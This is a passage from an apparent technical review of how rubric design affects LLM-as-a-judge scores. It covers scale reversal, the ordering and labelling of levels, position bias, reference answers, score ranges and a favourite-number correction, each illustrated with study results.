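But averaging any two scores can cancel some random error. Most of the advantage disappeared when the team compared one run in each direction with two runs in the same direction, using the four open models on all five benchmarks. The mixed pair was not clearly better than both the normal pair and the reversed pair in any of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. On BiGGen Bench, it was no better than the normal pair for any model.

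Part of the original gain may come from how ties were handled. Two normal runs of Gemma are nearly identical, so their average should be about as accurate as a single run. But on SummEval, the mixed average was 0.015 better than one normal run and 0.007 worse than the average of two. The two comparisons handled ties and missing scores differently, and averaging two whole-number scores can produce half points, which break many ties.

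Scale reversal is therefore more useful for testing a judge than for improving its scores. There is better evidence for averaging repeated scores. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested such design choices with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and found that the mean of several sampled scores agreed with human judgments more closely than a single score at temperature 0.

### The order and labels of the levels

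A less drastic change is to keep each number with its description but list the levels in a different order, or to replace the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. Qingquan Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried both with the Prometheus template, starting from a rubric listed from 1 to 5 with no reference answer. The table shows how many scores changed on BiGGen Bench.

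| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-32B | Mistral Small 24B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 24% | 29% | 31% | 46% |
| Listed in random order | 23% | 31% | 26% | 28% | 35% |
| Letters (A is best) | 18% | 20% | 25% | 25% | 31% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 20% | 29% | 22% | 33% |

These figures include the judges' ordinary inconsistency, because the team did not rerun the original prompt for comparison. In the scale-reversal study, judges changed between 3% and 19% of their BiGGen Bench scores on an identical rerun. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) gave other judges two versions of the Prometheus prompt and ran each ten times. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score.

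Most of the changes were also small. When the levels ran from 5 to 1, GPT-4o's scores changed by an average of 0.289 points. That average includes the scores that stayed the same. The 23.6% that changed did so by an average of 1.2 points (0.289 ÷ 0.236).

Agreement with human scores hardly changed, with the Pearson correlation shifting by between −0.031 and +0.022 across the 20 combinations in the table. Listing the levels from 5 to 1 raised the correlation slightly for all five judges on BiGGen Bench but lowered it for three of them on FLASK. Qingquan Li and colleagues recommend unusual formats such as descending order or letters, but gains this small and inconsistent are a weak reason to change a rubric. Someone who already has a working prompt would do better to keep its format fixed, so that scores from different dates remain comparable.

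### Judges that prefer the first or last level

Yuzheng Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, separated the effect of the order of the levels from ordinary inconsistency. They ran six open models with ten orders of the five levels, chosen so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that ignored position would choose each position 20% of the time, whatever scores it gave.

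No single order of rubric levels can suit every judge, because models differ in which positions they choose most often. On SummEval, gpt-oss-20B chose the first level listed 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%, while Gemma-3-27B chose the first 11.5% of the time and the last 31.4%. The larger gpt-oss-120B was close to even, at 20.3% and 21.1%.

The team compared the average score over the ten orders with the average of ten runs in the usual order. Averaging over the different orders clearly raised the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 cases, by 0.018 to 0.083, and never clearly lowered it. The largest gain was for gpt-oss-20B, one of the more biased judges. Ten random orders worked about as well as the balanced ones, and three balanced orders gave about 70% of the benefit. Repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8% of the benefit, because the judges ran at temperature 0 and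 mostly produced the same scores each time.

Unlike averaging the two scale directions, mixing the order of the levels was clearly better than repetition for some judges. It requires at least two extra calls per response, so it makes most sense for a judge that has shown a strong preference for one position.

Order could also change which response won, which matters to anyone who uses a judge to pick a single best answer. When the judges scored four responses to the same question, the mixed orders and the usual order gave different top responses for 15% to 41% of questions. Some of these cases may only be ties, because averaging over different orders produces fractions that separate responses with the same whole-number score.

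Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third. Writing the levels as continuous prose instead of a list made the bias about 20% stronger.

The order of the criteria also matters if a judge scores several in one call. Yuzheng Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position and compared its average scores in the positions where it scored highest and lowest. The typical difference was between 0.21 and 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and the largest was 0.80. Differences of this size are enough to move many responses across a pass mark. Scoring each criterion in its own call, which Huynh and colleagues had tested for a related reason, removes the effect.

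### The score on the reference answer

The Prometheus template labels its reference answer as a 5. Qingquan Li and colleagues tested the other scores by using reference answers that deserved a 1, 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produced these answers, with one model writing and the other checking.

DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen3 models tended to score responses close to the reference's score. For example, they gave more low scores when the reference had earned a 2. The reference labelled 5 did not shift scores as strongly, and it led to the closest, or nearly the closest, agreement with human scores.

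The test doesn't isolate the effect of the score label, because references with lower scores were also worse answers. The number might have influenced the judge, or the flawed text might have been less useful to it. Attaching different scores to the same text would separate these explanations. Either way, a prompt with only one reference answer should use an excellent one.

Adding the top-scoring reference changed 35% to 49% of scores, depending on the judge and dataset, which was more than most of the cosmetic edits did. Many of those changes were improvements. GPT-4o's Pearson correlation with human scores on FLASK was 0.592 without a reference and 0.656 with one, although a majority vote over three runs also helped raise the second figure. The share of scores that change is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the edit to the prompt should have had no effect on scores.

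### The range of the scale

Prometheus scores run from 1 to 5, but many prompts ask for a score out of 10 or 100. In January 2026, Weiyue Li, Zhao and colleagues compared three scoring ranges in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Twelve graduate students and six models rated the same 150 items from six benchmarks on each range, and could give fractional scores on all three.

The team averaged the scores within each group and compared the two averages using the intraclass correlation. Like Pearson correlation, it is 1 for perfect agreement, but it falls if one group's scores are consistently higher than the other's.

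| Range | Agreement between people and models | Average gap, as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The range from 0 to 5 gave the best result, but only by a small margin. On a five-point scale, the best and worst average gaps differ by about 0.06 points. The interval calculation from the 45-item study gives roughly 0.80 to 0.89 for the top result, which includes the other two results, though a paired comparison would be more precise.

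The best scoring range also varied by benchmark. Agreement was highest with a 0 to 10 scale on MT-Bench and with a 0 to 100 scale on STS-B, where the task is to rate how similar two sentences are. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so these exceptions could be due to chance.

The choice of judge had a much larger effect. On the scale from 0 to 5, agreement with people was 0.816 for GPT-4o and 0.596 for Mistral 7B. The students changed scales along with the models, so the experiment doesn't show which range a judge should use to reproduce an existing set of human scores. A scale from 0 to 5 is a sensible default, but there is little reason to convert a rubric that already works on another scale.

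### Favourite numbers

A judge may also favour particular numbers regardless of the text. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured this by asking five open models, including Prometheus 2 7B, for a random whole number within the scoring range. A model without a preference would give every number the same probability. For each number y, the correction is:

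B(y) = log(uniform probability of y) − log(model's probability of y)

The method multiplies B(y) by a strength λ and adds the result to the model's internal score for y before turning the internal scores into probabilities. Suppose there are five possible grades and a model picks 4 half the time when asked for a random number. Then B(4) = log(0.2 ÷ 0.5) = −0.92. With λ = 1, the method multiplies the weight of a 4 by 0.4 when the model grades a text.

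The best version put the grading instructions before the request for a random number. For coherence in news summaries, it raised the average rank correlation with human scores from 0.344 to 0.380, and Prometheus 2's correlation from 0.347 to 0.387. For the helpfulness of chatbot answers, the average barely changed, from 0.130 to 0.138, and Prometheus 2's correlation fell slightly. Asato and colleagues used human scores to choose λ, so the correction needs some human ratings. It also requires access to the model's probabilities.

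Favourite numbers cause more trouble when the range has unusual limits. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Doyun Kim, Chanwoo Kim and colleagues, November 2026) compared 13 main score ranges and several more with odd limits, using prompts without level descriptions. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini's most common score was 7.0, which it gave 58.5% of the time, apparently because 7.0 is a round number and the maximum is not. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, a 7.0 becomes (7.0 − 6.2) ÷ (7.2 − 6.2) × 100 = 80.

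As a result, 81.5% of the converted scores differed by more than 10 points from the scores GPT-5-mini gave on an ordinary 0-to-100 scale. On a scale from 6 to 7, which is equally narrow but has a round maximum, the figure was 16.0%. This test had no repeat run either, but inconsistency between runs could not alone explain such a large difference.

The most effective remedy the team tried was to state that the maximum score means a fully correct answer and the minimum a completely incorrect one. These are in effect two short level descriptions. When the scale ran from 6.2 to 7.2, 64.8% of scores on maths problems were more than 10 points away from those given on a scale from 0 to 5. Adding the descriptions cut that share to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Few people would choose such a range, but the result suggests that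 anyone who must use an unusual scale should at least describe its ends.

More ordinary ranges caused smaller shifts. On Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini's average score, converted to a 100-point scale, was 97.4 when the range was 0 to 5 and 93.3 when it was 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Some other judges were much more sensitive to the range. When it changed from 0 to 5 to the unusual 0.74 to 1.48, 99.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's scores shifted by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% of GPT-5.4's.

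These shifts did not change how the systems ranked. GPT-5-mini put eight models in the same order on all six score ranges that Doyun Kim and colleagues compared, for both maths problems and Arena-Hard, even though two of the ranges lowered the average Arena-Hard score by more than 9 points. A developer who only wants to rank models can therefore largely ignore the range, but one who requires a minimum score, such as 90 out of 100, has to reset that threshold whenever the scale changes.
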